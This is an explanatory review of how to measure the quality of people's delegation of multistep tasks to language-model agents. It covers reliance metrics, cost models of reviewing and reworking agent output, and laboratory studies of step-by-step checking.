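# Measuring delegation quality for multistep tasks handed to language-model agents

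## From single questions to tasks with many steps

Delegation quality is how close a person comes to the best available division of work with an AI agent, including the checking that the person does. An agent here is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a file editor, a terminal or a browser. In software, its work often takes the form of a pull request, which is a proposed change to a shared code base. A maintainer, someone responsible for that code, reviews the change and merges or rejects it.

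Handing work over differs from asking for advice. A developer who asks a chatbot whether a function contains a bug gets an opinion and then decides what to do, but one who tells an agent to fix the bug gets a changed function, possibly before forming any view of what was wrong with it. *Delegating or Doing?* (2026) counts any use of an agent that can act on external systems as delegation. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, add that the delegator passes on authority and responsibility along with part of the task. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on how well people rely on AI and found three definitions of good reliance, all of which assume that the person makes the final decision, as with advice.

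So the established measures are measures of taking advice, and some of them carry over to delegation better than others.

### Measures for advice

The usual experiment copies a set-up that psychologists developed to study advice between people. One person, the judge, answers a question, hears an adviser's opinion, and answers again. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), studies with an AI as the adviser surged around 2020 and typically used models that predict a single label, such as "fake" or "genuine". In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) explain that when the judge's final answer matches correct advice, the experimenter needs the first answer to tell whether the judge recognised good advice or already had the same answer.

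Suppose Ada and Ben each judge whether ten short pieces of code contain a bug, answering yes or no for each. Their first answers are the same. Both then see the same answers from an AI and may change their own.

| Item | First answer (Ada and Ben) | AI's answer | Ada's final answer | Ben's final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | right | right |
| 2 | right | right | right | right |
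| 3 | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| 4 | wrong | right | right | right |
| 5 | wrong | right | right | right |
| 6 | wrong | right | right | right |
| 7 | wrong | right | wrong | right |
| 8 | right | wrong | right | right |
| 9 | right | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| 10 | right | wrong | wrong | right |

With only two possible answers, a disagreement means that exactly one side is right. That happens on items 4 to 10. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, give the formulas for the common measures in one place, and on the ten items they come out like this:

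| Measure | Definition | Ada | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | final answers that match the AI's, out of all items | 8/10 | 8/10 |
| Switch fraction | changes to the AI's answer, out of items with initial disagreement | 5/7 | 5/7 |
| Accuracy | right final answers, out of all items | 6/10 | 8/10 |
| Accuracy under initial disagreement | right final answers on the items with initial disagreement, out of those items | 4/7 | 6/7 |
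| RAIR (relative AI reliance) | changes to the AI's answer, out of items where the person was first wrong and the AI right | 3/4 | 4/4 |
| RSR (relative self-reliance) | own answers kept, out of items where the person was first right and the AI wrong | 1/3 | 2/3 |

Ada and Ben followed the AI equally often, whether one counts agreements or switches, but Ben got eight answers right and Ada got six. Each would have scored five unaided, the AI alone would have scored six, and always picking the better of their own answer and the AI's would have given nine. RAIR and RSR show that Ada lost points by giving up a correct answer on two of the three items where she was right at first and the AI was wrong. Raees and Papangelis also criticize agreement and switch fractions for missing such differences. Each fraction appears in eight of their 22 studies, ten use RAIR, and nine use RSR.

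Schemmer and colleagues proposed RAIR and RSR as a pair, with an ideal value of 1 on both. They deliberately leave out items 1 to 3 because, when the person and the AI start from the same answer, an observer cannot see whether the person relied on anything. An older scheme counts item 3 as over-reliance on the AI, although Ada would have got it wrong anyway. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) compares the two schemes.

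The two measures proved useful in an experiment that Schemmer and colleagues ran with 200 people recruited online. Each person read 16 hotel reviews, judged them fake or genuine, saw an AI's verdict and judged again. Without explanations, people switched to the AI's correct answer in about 30% of the cases where they had first been wrong (RAIR). With the influential words highlighted, they did so in about 39%. RSR barely changed (72% against 69%). The highlighting therefore seems to have helped people accept good advice without making them more likely to accept bad advice, though the p-value for the gain is 0.05 and neither group did significantly better with the AI than without it. Each person's RAIR is also based on few cases, because the researchers chose the reviews so that the AI was right on exactly half. That leaves at most eight reviews per person, minus any the person had already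 judged correctly.

Researchers still work this way. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons, but people did not get better at telling good advice from bad. Explanations made people follow the AI more, and the size of that effect did not differ measurably between correct and incorrect advice. People overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7% of the time) as without them (40.0%).

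### Measures for handing over

None of this transfers directly to delegation, because the delegator never gets to switch. Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, define a delegation scenario as one in which the person has to act without knowing the AI's solution to the case at hand. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) explains that the advice studies assume the person can make their own prediction for every case and looks at the AI's recommendation before deciding, but a delegator may do neither.

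One can still ask who would have done better on each item. Let H be the set of items that the person hands over and B the set of items that the agent does better than the person. Two shares then play the part of RAIR and RSR:

$$\text{delegation precision}=\frac{|H\cap B|}{|H|},\qquad \text{delegation coverage}=\frac{|H\cap B|}{|B|}$$

Precision is the share of items the person hands over that the agent does better than the person would. Coverage is the share of items the agent does better that the person hands over.

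Suppose Carla faces the same ten items as Ada and Ben and would have given the same unaided answers. The agent does better on items 4 to 7. Carla hands over items 1, 4, 5, 6 and 8 and answers the rest herself. Her precision is 3/5, her coverage is 3/4, and seven of the ten answers are right. If she had handed over everything, her coverage would have been perfect and her precision 4/10, with six right answers. If she had handed over only item 4, her precision would have been perfect and her coverage 1/4, again with six right answers. Reporting only coverage hides too much delegation, and reporting only precision hides too little.

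Carla and the agent both get item 1 right, so delegating it lowers her precision without reducing accuracy. If delegating it saved her a minute, it was a good decision. Right-or-wrong scoring doesn't count time saved, which is often why people delegate longer tasks.

Scoring Carla also requires knowing how she would have answered the items she delegated. In a laboratory, researchers can find out by having her answer every item herself in a separate round. Outside the laboratory, hardly anyone has the same job done twice to see who does it better, and this problem affects every kind of evidence on longer tasks.

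For single items, Fügener and colleagues recommend doing the item yourself if you are certain of the answer and delegating it if you are not. They argue that this is safe because delegating something you cannot do cannot lower the result, whatever the other party's ability. But the rule requires people to know what they can do, an ability Fügener and colleagues call metaknowledge. In experiments on classifying images, people and AI together beat the AI alone only when the AI did the delegating. The human delegators tried to follow the rule and showed little aversion to the AI, but they misjudged which images they could classify themselves.

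Several other papers use precision and coverage, or similar measures. In *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022), people wrote rules for when a model could moderate online comments on its own, and the researchers scored the rules by how many comments they caught and by the model's precision on those comments. These scores compare the model with the truth but don't account for what the person would have done. *MetaCogAgent* (2026) reports something closer to delegation precision for a system in which agents pass tasks to one another. The agents reassigned 218 of 700 tasks, and 83.5% of those went to an agent with higher accuracy than the original one. This figure doesn't show how many of the other 482 tasks would also have gone better with a different agent, which coverage would measure.

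### Four assumptions that fail on longer work

All of these scores depend on conditions that a quiz meets but everyday work usually doesn't. For example, a developer might want to add a password reset to a small web application, so that users who have forgotten their password can enter an email address, receive a link and choose a new password. Somebody has to decide how long the link stays valid, set up storage for it in the database, write the code that sends the email and the code that accepts the new password, build the page and test the whole feature.

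A task with many steps can involve more than one decision about delegation. The developer can hand over the whole task in one sentence, design the security-sensitive part and leave the page and the email to the agent, or write half of the code and ask the agent to finish it. Subtasks are parts of the task that one could keep or hand over separately. Partial delegation means handing over some subtasks, or part of one, and doing the rest oneself. Each hand-over also requires further decisions, which *SearchSwarm* (2026) lists as when to delegate, how to scope the subtask, what context to give, and how to fit the result back into the larger work. For example, a developer may choose the right subtask to delegate but forget to mention that the application already has a module for sending email.

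Researchers have tried to measure delegation in two ways. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), two researchers rated each recorded session on a five-level scale by how much of the decision the human kept. This captures degrees of delegation, but a single rating per session cannot show which parts the person kept. *MS-Eval* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares individual hand-overs with a reference plan for each of 166 office-type tasks. The plan sets out which subtasks a lead agent should pass to helper agents and when. Precision is the share of actual hand-overs that match the plan, and coverage is the share of planned hand-overs that were matched. The paper also counts the tasks on which the lead agent should have delegated but did not, out of 89 that called for delegation, and the tasks on which it delegated needlessly, out of 77 that did not.

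This sensibly extends the ten-item calculation by replacing items with subtasks, but B now has a different meaning. The annotators based their plans on the task descriptions and two principles, to run as much as possible in parallel and to keep exploratory reading away from the lead agent. A high score therefore means that the lead agent divided the work as the annotators would have. It does not show whether another division would have worked as well or better. Because the delegators here are agents, the scores also do not measure human judgement.

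**Steps depend on each other.** On the quiz, handing over item 4 had no effect on item 5. In the password reset, the way the link is stored determines what the later code has to do. If the agent stores it in a form that anyone with access to the database can read, the code that accepts the new password will be written for that form, the tests will check for it, and switching to a safer form later will mean changing all of them. Who is better at a step also depends on everything done before it. The developer might write the password code better than the agent after writing the database part, but worse if the agent wrote that part, because the developer would first have to read and understand the agent's version.

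This makes the best division much harder to find. For ten independent items, ten comparisons between person and agent are enough. Ten dependent subtasks, each assigned wholly to the person or the agent, can be divided in 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, ways, and in principle any of these could be the best. It also makes early decisions matter more. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) points out that longer autonomous runs give people fewer chances to step in and raise the consequences of the first instructions and the final checks. RAIR and RSR have single-step versions, and the laboratory experiments on step-by-step reliance show how much these can measure.

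**Outcomes can be partly right.** The agent's password reset may mostly work but send an ugly email, ignore the project's conventions, or fail for users with unusual addresses. Partial credit is a score between failure and success for work that is incomplete or needs fixing. Rework is the time spent correcting, redoing or removing delegated work, before or after someone accepts it. RAIR and RSR cannot use partial credit as currently defined, because both require the person's and the AI's answers to be marked right or wrong on each item. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have tried these measures mostly on classification tasks with a fixed correct answer and an accept-or-reject choice, and that the output of generative models often has no such answer.

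The score can also change after the work is accepted. Suppose the reset link keeps working after the user has used it. Every test passes, the maintainer merges the pull request, and nobody notices the fault until somebody finds an old email and takes over an account. A hidden defect is a fault in delegated work that is still undetected when the work is accepted. Hidden defects undermine the argument that the rule about delegating when uncertain is safe. A wrong answer on a quiz is equally bad whoever gives it, so a person who would have been wrong anyway loses nothing by delegating. But a developer who knows they cannot build a secure password reset may leave the feature out or ask a colleague. The same developer with an agent may ship an insecure one, which is worse than having none.

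**The person also chooses how closely to review the work, and review takes time.** In the advice experiments, the person has already worked through the question before seeing the AI's answer, so checking the advice mostly means comparing two answers. The developer who delegated the password reset has no such answer. They can click through the feature once and merge it, read only the code that handles the link, or read every line and try to break the feature. Review depth is how much of an agent's work the person checks and how closely. Researchers can measure it by the minutes spent, the share of the output read or the number of checks made. Reading every line may take longer than writing the feature would have, in which case there was little point in delegating it.

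People seem to weigh the effort of checking even for single questions. Casolin and colleagues describe five studies by Vasconcelos and others that support the idea that accepting AI answers unchecked is often a choice, since people check more when checking is easier and when a correct result pays better. With agents, checking can take more work and mistakes can do more harm. Tomašev and colleagues point out that some results, such as a formal proof, are easy to verify, while open-ended research takes expensive and laborious oversight. They add that an irreversible action, such as deleting a database, calls for stricter control than a draft the person can discard.

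Review also changes what the earlier scores mean. Having the agent write the code that handles the link may be the best division of work available if the developer reads that code closely and catches that the link never expires, but it is a bad one if the developer clicks through the feature once and merges it. Delegation precision is the same in both cases because it depends only on who did what.

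## Formal models of time, review and rework

Formal models express work, review and rework in one unit, usually minutes of human time, so a user can compare doing a step themselves with checking and fixing the agent's version. OpenAI published a simple model of this kind for whole tasks.

### One draft, one review

In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked experienced professionals from 44 occupations to turn their own work into tasks for AI models. On a subset of 220 tasks, other experts from the same occupation ranked the AI's result against the professional's, with neither labeled. Doing a task by hand took 404 minutes on average. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, was about 90 times faster, which works out to roughly 4.5 minutes per draft.

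A factor of 90 leaves out the person who has to read the draft and deal with its faults. The paper therefore also models an expert who asks for a draft, reviews it, uses it if it is good enough, and otherwise does the task by hand. The expected time is

$$T_1 = M + R + (1-w)H$$

Here M is the model's time, R the review time, H the expert's time by hand, and w the share of drafts that graders rated better than the expert's own work. R was 109 minutes, and w was 39% for GPT-5. That gives 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, which is 1.12 times faster than working by hand. The expert could also keep asking for new drafts until one is good enough. That takes 1/w drafts on average, so the expected time is

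$$T_\infty = \frac{M+R}{w}$$

or about 291 minutes, a speed-up of 1.39.

Both strategies save time only if w is greater than (M + R)/H, which is about 28% here. The older GPT-4o won only 12.5% of comparisons, so trying it once made the expert slower (0.87 times the unaided speed), and trying it repeatedly more than doubled the time (0.46 times the unaided speed).

These results rest on several assumptions, and they do not all push in the same direction.

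**The speed-up calculation counts a draft as acceptable only if it beats the expert's.** Someone who delegates usually just needs a draft that is good enough to use. When Patwardhan and colleagues had further experts rate the GPT-5 drafts that had lost, about 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", 23% placed the draft above the human work, and most of the rest were "acceptable but subpar". If only the bad and catastrophic drafts needed redoing, at most 18% of all drafts would fail (0.61 × 0.29), and the one-try speed-up would be about 2.2.

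In the paper's formal model, a failed draft means starting again, but an expert who finds one wrong total in a spreadsheet normally corrects it. The paper also concedes that the formal model over-penalises the language model on repeated tries, because people improve their prompts and get quicker at reviewing.

The formula for repeated tries assumes that every draft has the same chance of success. If GPT-5 always succeeded on 39% of tasks and never on the others, asking again would be useless and the formula would be far too optimistic. The models also won more often on short tasks than on long ones, so the tasks that take longest to redo fail more often. Multiplying the average failure rate by the average task time of 404 minutes therefore understates the time spent on rework.

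The formula assumes that the reviewer never accepts a bad draft. This assumption matters most for delegation quality, because the formula doesn't count the harm from defects the reviewer misses. The paper acknowledges that it leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, which occurred in about 3% of GPT-5's losing drafts.

The formula also has no term for writing the request. The tasks came with full instructions, and GPT-5 did worse when the researchers cut the prompts to an average of 42% of their original length. R is the time graders took to assess a result for a comparison, and checking a draft before sending it to a client may take more or less time.

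### When the reviewer misses faults

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) keeps GDPval's measurements but drops two of its assumptions. It lets the extra work after a failed draft range from none to a complete redo, and the share of acceptable drafts range from 39% upwards. The one-try speed-up for GPT-5 then lies between 1.12 and 3.56. The upper figure assumes that every draft is perfect and the expert still reviews it, so the expert's unaided time is divided by drafting time plus review time, or 404/(4.5 + 109). With instant drafts it would be 404/109, or about 3.7. Better models therefore cannot raise the speed-up above about 3.7 unless review gets faster or the expert stops reviewing every draft.

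The range is wide because GDPval did not measure how long experts take to repair a draft. It also says nothing about what they miss. For that, Lijo treats review as a search, using a formula from wartime research on finding targets. If a draft has a fault and the reviewer takes κ minutes on average to find one, the chance of finding it within V minutes is

$$s(V)=1-e^{-V/\kappa}$$

With κ = 5, a reviewer finds the fault 63% of the time in five minutes and 95% of the time in fifteen. Each extra minute raises the probability of finding it by less than the one before.

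Let q be the probability that a draft is faulty, F the cost of repairing a fault the reviewer finds, and c the cost of one that gets through. The reviewer who wants to keep total minutes as low as possible, including the later ones, should check for

$$V^*=\kappa\ln\frac{q}{q^\dagger},\qquad q^\dagger=\frac{\kappa}{c-F}$$

and should not check at all if q is below q<sup>†</sup>. In the paper's example a repair takes 10 minutes and a missed fault costs 600, so q<sup>†</sup> is about 0.85%. If one draft in ten is faulty, the reviewer should spend about 12 minutes on each. If one in a hundred is, they should spend less than a minute. In both cases 0.85% of drafts go out with a fault. A better model saves the careful reviewer time, but fewer faults get through only once the model is so reliable that checking no longer pays.

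A reviewer who overestimates the model's reliability tenfold will spend about 12 minutes less checking each draft, but will lose 33.5 minutes per draft overall because ten times as many faults get through. A reviewer who underestimates its reliability tenfold loses only about 7 minutes per draft. A measure that counts time only until the work is accepted would therefore rank the over-trusting reviewer above the well-calibrated one.

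These exact results depend on the search formula. In simulations with other detection curves, the logarithmic rule failed, but over-trust still never made the work slower or cleaner. Lijo also ran a test in which one AI model reviewed financial briefs drafted by another. When the reviewer was told that 3% of drafts had errors and the true figure was 30%, it looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. When it was told the true rate, no briefs went out with a wrong figure. The formula recommends checking a moderate amount, but the reviewer nearly always checked everything or nothing. The test provides little evidence about people. Lijo is also a single independent researcher who had substantial help from Claude, and the reviewer was itself a Claude model.

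The paper also defines a break-even defect cost, which doesn't depend on a theory of search. When delegation saves time but lets more faults through, this is the number of minutes saved divided by the number of extra faults. Delegation saves time overall only if a missed fault takes less time than this to deal with. Lijo calculates it for an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, in which consultants worked on a problem chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants with GPT-4 and some advice on prompting took 26.2 minutes and were right 60.0% of the time, while those without it took 37.7 minutes and were right 84.5% of the time. On average, GPT-4 saved 11.5 minutes and added 0.245 wrong answers, so it saved time overall only if someone could catch and undo a wrong answer in less than about 47 minutes.

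Skipping review requires knowing that q is below the threshold. In the 600-minute example, establishing this with 95% confidence takes 352 consecutive checked drafts without a fault. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, propose a method that uses such checks more efficiently. One AI writes an answer, and another scores it and sends it back for revision if the score is low. The organisation has to choose the passing score and the number of attempts. Experts first judge answers that the system would have released on trial tasks. The organisation then applies a statistical test to these judgements and discards every combination of passing score and number of attempts not shown to be safe enough. From the remaining combinations, it uses the one that releases the most answers.

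On questions about financial reports, with up to 5% errors allowed, the share of answers released without review rose from 2.50% to 24.17% as the experts judged more answers. About 1.20% of the released answers were wrong. Simpler rules, which released an answer after consistently high scores from the AI verifier, either exceeded the 5% limit or released at most 1.30% of the answers. Cho and Sun also prove that neither a stricter passing score nor more attempts necessarily lowers the error rate.

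The method suits an office that answers thousands of similar questions with the same AI. A developer who adds a password reset to an application once has no trial set to learn from. Even in the financial example, three quarters of the questions still went to experts.

### Keep, delegate with light review or delegate with deep review

The same accounting works for parts of a task. For each subtask, a developer can do it by hand, delegate it and review it lightly, or delegate it and review it deeply. Leaving out prompting and waiting, the expected cost of delegating is

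$$V+q\,\bigl[sF+(1-s)c\bigr]$$

where V is now the review time for that subtask, s the share of faults the review catches, and q, F and c have the same meanings as before.

Suppose the developer takes 60 minutes to design the password reset by hand, and the agent gets the design right half the time. If the developer catches a fault during review, they spend 60 minutes redoing the design. If they miss it, they also have to redo 60 minutes of later work, for a total of 120 minutes.

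| Plan for the design | Expected minutes |
|---|---|
| By hand | 60 |
| Delegate, 20-minute review that catches every fault | 20 + 0.5 × 60 = 50 |
| Delegate, 20-minute review that catches 60% | 20 + 0.5 × (0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 120) = 62 |
| Delegate, 25-minute review that catches 90% | 25 + 0.5 × (0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 120) = 58 |
| Delegate, no review | 0.5 × 120 = 60 |

If the reviewer were perfect, as GDPval assumes, delegation would take ten minutes less than working by hand. With a reviewer who catches 60% of faults, it takes two minutes more, and the review wastes time, since delegating without it takes only 60 minutes. With five more minutes of review and a 90% catch rate, delegation is the better choice again. Judging whether it was right to delegate this design therefore requires knowing how well this developer reviews designs.

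The time lost to a missed fault matters as much. If the fault surfaces weeks later and adds 240 minutes, the total with the 25-minute review is 64 minutes, and the developer should do the design by hand.

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) gives a general model in which a worker chooses how likely they are to delegate and how hard to check, with diminishing returns to checking. The expected benefit is proportional to the probability of delegating, so the best choice is always to delegate fully or not at all. A small difference in reviewing skill can therefore reverse the decision. In the design example, delegating with a 25-minute review breaks even with working by hand when the review catches 83% of faults, so a developer who catches 80% should do the design by hand and one who catches 86% should delegate it.

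Near that point the two plans take almost the same time, so choosing the wrong one hardly matters. Delegation precision counts wrong choices, so it treats a one-minute mistake like a one-day mistake. The switch becomes gradual, with a region of partial delegation, if Huang and colleagues add a penalty that rises with the amount delegated.

The best plan also depends on whose time is counted. Huang and colleagues separate the worker's interests from the institution's and show that a worker who delegates rationally can still make the institution worse off, because the worker does the checking while the institution bears most of the consequences of failure. They illustrate how the model could use real data with records of 38 chest X-rays that a clinician read both alone and with an AI's predictions. Alone, the clinician matched the expert diagnosis on all 14 conditions in 44.7% of cases, and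 the AI alone did so in 36.8%. With the AI, the clinician did so in 39.5% of cases and took about two thirds as long as when working alone. The theory predicts this pattern for a weak reviewer, though the clinician's two results differ by only two cases.

### The gap between the chosen plan and the best one

If we know how many minutes each option takes, we can measure delegation quality as the difference in minutes between the chosen plan and the best one. Suppose the password reset has three subtasks, a light review catches 60% of faults, a deep review catches 90%, and the developer's own work has no faults.

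| Subtask | Agent's work faulty | Fault found / missed (minutes) | Light / deep review (minutes) | Total by hand | Total with light review | Total with deep review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 50% | 60 / 120 | 20 / 25 | 60 | 62 | 58 |
| Code that handles the link | 30% | 50 / 550 | 10 / 25 | 50 | 85 | 55 |
| Page | 10% | 10 / 110 | 5 / 10 | 40 | 10 | 12 |

The best plan delegates the design with a deep review, writes the link code by hand, and delegates the page with a light review. It takes 58 + 50 + 10 = 118 minutes, against 150 for doing everything by hand. Delegating all three subtasks with light reviews takes 157 minutes, which is 39 more than the best plan and longer than working without the agent. Delegating the design and the link code with deep reviews and building the page by hand takes 153 minutes, 35 more than the best plan, even though both plans delegate two of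 the three subtasks.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* splits such gaps into two parts for people taking advice from an AI. It compares the person's result with the best result available to someone who relies on the AI equally often. The difference between these results comes from relying on the AI in the wrong cases, and the rest of the gap comes from relying on it too often or too rarely. The 35-minute gap comes entirely from picking the wrong subtasks. For the developer who delegated everything, the best plan with three delegated subtasks takes 123 minutes, so 5 of the 39 minutes come from delegating too much. The other 34 come from reviewing too lightly, a loss that advice studies do not separate out.

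All these totals are averages over what might happen, worked out from rates the developer could have known beforehand. Judging the same choices by what did happen gives different results. Suppose the developer delegates the design with the 25-minute review:

- If the agent's design is right, the review finds nothing, and delegating without any review would have saved 25 minutes.
- If the design is wrong and the developer notices, the total is 85 minutes, 25 more than doing it by hand.
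- If the design is wrong and the developer misses the fault, the total is 145 minutes, 85 more than doing it by hand.

In hindsight a better plan always exists, and on average it would have been 28 minutes better, even though no plan available at the time beat this one. A developer who always designs by hand has an average hindsight gap of 30 minutes. The gap therefore reflects both bad judgement and bad luck, and in this example nearly all of it is luck. A fairer test compares plans by what the person could have known, but it requires good estimates of how often the agent fails and how often this reviewer notices, and a single finished project can't provide them.

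### Handing over several steps together

The table adds up subtasks as if they were independent, but the design row depends on later work. A missed design fault takes the developer 120 minutes to correct, including an hour spent repeating later work. If the agent did that later work and could redo it with almost no human time, a missed fault would take the developer about as long to correct as a caught one. Delegating the design without review would then take about 30 minutes of the developer's time instead of 60.

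Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, build an economic theory on this effect. A data scientist might ask an AI to find some data, analyse it and draft a report, and then check only the report. They call such a run of steps a chain. If any step goes wrong the AI tries the whole chain again, so with t as the time for one check of the final output and p<sub>1</sub> to p<sub>n</sub> as the chances that each step succeeds, the expected cost is

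$$\frac{t}{p_1\,p_2\cdots p_n}$$

Their main example has three steps. The paper gives no unit of time, so the table reads the numbers as minutes.

| Step | By hand | One check of the AI's output | AI succeeds | With AI, checked separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| Middle | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
| Last | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

If each step is assigned separately, the person does the first two and the AI does only the last, for a total of 35.4 minutes. Handing over all three and checking only the final result takes 4/(0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9), or 15.6 minutes, because the AI needs about four attempts but each requires only one short check. The AI usually gets the middle step wrong, but it is still given that step because having the person do it would interrupt the chain. This best plan would score 1 out of 3 on delegation precision measured step by step.

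The theory assumes that checking the end of a chain takes the same time however long the chain is. Demirer and colleagues note that checking time could instead grow with length, and that chaining would still be worthwhile if the growth were small enough. In their example, if each additional step added more than about 16 seconds to every check, checking after the middle step as well would be better than a single check at the end. Giving the middle step to the AI would remain the better choice until the extra checking took more than about five minutes per step.

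They also assume that the final check always reveals a fault anywhere in the chain. This matters a lot because about 74% of the attempts in the example fail. If the reviewer instead caught 90% of failed attempts, about 22% of the results they accepted would be faulty, compared with about 1% if only the last step went to the AI. The chain would save about 23 minutes, so by the break-even calculation it is worthwhile only if a missed fault does less harm than losing roughly 109 minutes. A missed security hole in a password reset would do far more harm than that.

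The order of steps matters too. In another of the paper's examples, a workflow has two steps that the AI does fairly well and two that it does badly. When they alternate, doing all four by hand takes the least time, 28 minutes. When the two steps the AI does fairly well are adjacent, it can do both with a single check, and the total falls to about 24 minutes. So a person who delegates nothing may be making the right choice, and a count of the steps an AI could do will not show this.

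In data on which work people do with AI, Demirer and colleagues find that steps done with AI tend to be next to each other. People also use AI for a smaller share of the steps suited to it when those steps are scattered through a process. A language model supplied the order of the steps for occupations, but the pattern also appears in business processes that practitioners had put in order themselves. This is evidence that people group steps as the theory predicts, but not that they choose the cheapest groups.

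### Where to check and how finely to split

Longer chains need more checks because small error rates compound. Liang (2026) points out in *The Novelty Bottleneck* that an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps without an error only 37% of the time. At 95% per step, it does so 0.6% of the time. To keep the chance of no errors between checks at 80% or more, a person would have to check every 22 steps at 99% accuracy and every 4 steps at 95%.

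Liang divides the human effort into specifying the work, splitting it up, checking it and correcting it, and argues that all of these grow in proportion to the size of the task until the agent can do it without help. Liang acknowledges that this conclusion follows largely from the model's assumptions that a fixed share of decisions needs a person and that reviewers must read a fixed share of the output. An agent that learned the person's wishes during the task would weaken the first assumption, and automated tests would weaken the second.

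Liang and Demirer and colleagues make opposite assumptions about whether checking time grows with the amount of work. Both kinds of check exist. Clicking through a finished password reset takes about as long whether the agent built one page or the whole feature, while reading its code takes longer the more of it there is. But clicking through is unlikely to show that a reset link never expires. Checks that don't take longer as the work grows are often shallow, and a model that combines their short duration with the catch rate of a close reading will overestimate the best chain length.

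*When Should Users Check?* (2025) presents an algorithm for placing checks to minimise the user's total time. At each checkpoint the user confirms whether the result so far looks right. If it doesn't, they go through the steps since the last checkpoint one by one until they find and correct the first mistake, and the agent redoes everything after that point. Checking more often takes more time when nothing is wrong but leaves fewer steps to search and repeat when something is. The algorithm works backwards from the final step, which always gets a check, and records for each earlier step where the next checkpoint should be. If a correction changes what the agent does next, the schedule has to be computed again.

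Checking more often does not help much if a part is hard to judge at any point. For such parts, Tomašev and colleagues propose "contract-first decomposition". The delegator hands over a piece of work only if its outcome can be verified precisely, and otherwise splits it further until each piece fits an available check, such as an automated test or a formal proof. For example, "Design the password reset" would become smaller requirements that tests can confirm, such as that a link stops working after one use and after an hour.

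In the invented example, suppose that such a split let the developer catch 90% of design faults in 10 minutes instead of 25. Delegating the design would then take 43 minutes, 17 less than doing it by hand, even if the agent were no better at design than before. But if writing the requirements took more than 17 minutes, designing by hand would be faster. Splitting also breaks up the chains that save time in Demirer and colleagues' theory, so it helps only when the separate checks catch enough extra faults, or take little enough time, to make up for the additional stops.

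Tomašev and colleagues use "delegation overhead" to mean the combined work of negotiating, specifying and verifying a delegated task. They infer that short, low-risk and predictable tasks below some minimum size are better done directly. For example, a developer who wants to change the wording on the reset page may finish sooner by typing the new sentence than by describing the change to an agent, waiting for it and checking the result.

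## Laboratory experiments on step-by-step reliance

The formal models assume a rate at which reviewers catch faults. Laboratory experiments can measure how well people judge an AI's work, and since 2025 a few have done so step by step. RAIR and RSR score only whole answers, so they cannot show where in a longer task a person went wrong. Scores for single steps might show this, but they are useful only if people who judge the steps well also judge the whole well.

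### Checking a claim in three parts

He, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance*, asked 233 people recruited online to decide whether ten factual claims were true. An AI system had split each claim into three sub-facts, picked three Wikipedia excerpts for each, judged whether each sub-fact was true and combined the answers into a verdict. For example, it split a claim about the General Agreement on Trade in Services into the sub-facts that the agreement is a treaty, that its purpose is to extend the trading system to services, and that all members of the World Trade Organization are parties to it. The AI's verdict was right on seven of the ten claims.

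All participants judged each claim from the excerpts, then saw the AI's verdict and gave a final answer. The control group judged the claim as a whole and saw only the verdict. A second group also judged the claim as a whole, but saw the AI's sub-facts and its answers to them along with the verdict. Two other groups judged the sub-facts one by one before seeing the AI's answers, and one of these also had to rate how useful each excerpt was.

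The paper defines two step-level scores, in which AR stands for appropriate reliance. With N claims of M sub-facts each, d<sub>ij</sub> as the person's judgement of sub-fact j in claim i, and g<sub>ij</sub> as the correct answer,

$$\text{AR-Intermediate}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathbb{1}[d_{ij}=g_{ij}]$$

Here N is 10 and M is 3, so the score is the share of the 30 sub-facts the person judged correctly. AR-Evidence is the share of the person's excerpt ratings that match an expert's, again averaged over the steps. One of the paper's authors supplied the answer key for both.

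AR-Intermediate measures how accurately people judge the sub-facts before they see the AI's answers, so despite its name it doesn't measure reliance on those answers. Someone who gets all 30 right and then accepts every wrong verdict from the AI still scores 1. People do rely on how the AI splits the claim and which excerpts it chooses. Measuring RAIR at the step level would require people to answer each sub-fact again after seeing the AI's answer, but in this experiment they revised only the verdict.

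The table shows the results. The two middle columns are averages of the paper's figures for single claims.

| Condition | Accuracy, all claims | Accuracy, AI right (7 claims) | Accuracy, AI wrong (3 claims) | RAIR | RSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 0.71 | 86% | 34% | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Verdict and the AI's steps | 0.67 | 86% | 24% | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Judging each step first | 0.66 | 80% | 34% | 0.48 | 0.65 |
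| Judging each step and rating excerpts | 0.62 | 74% | 32% | 0.52 | 0.46 |

The AI alone scored 0.70, so the best group did about as well as it would have by copying every verdict. The differences in accuracy and RSR are statistically significant, but those in RAIR are not. Each person's RSR is based on at most three claims, so it is noisy.

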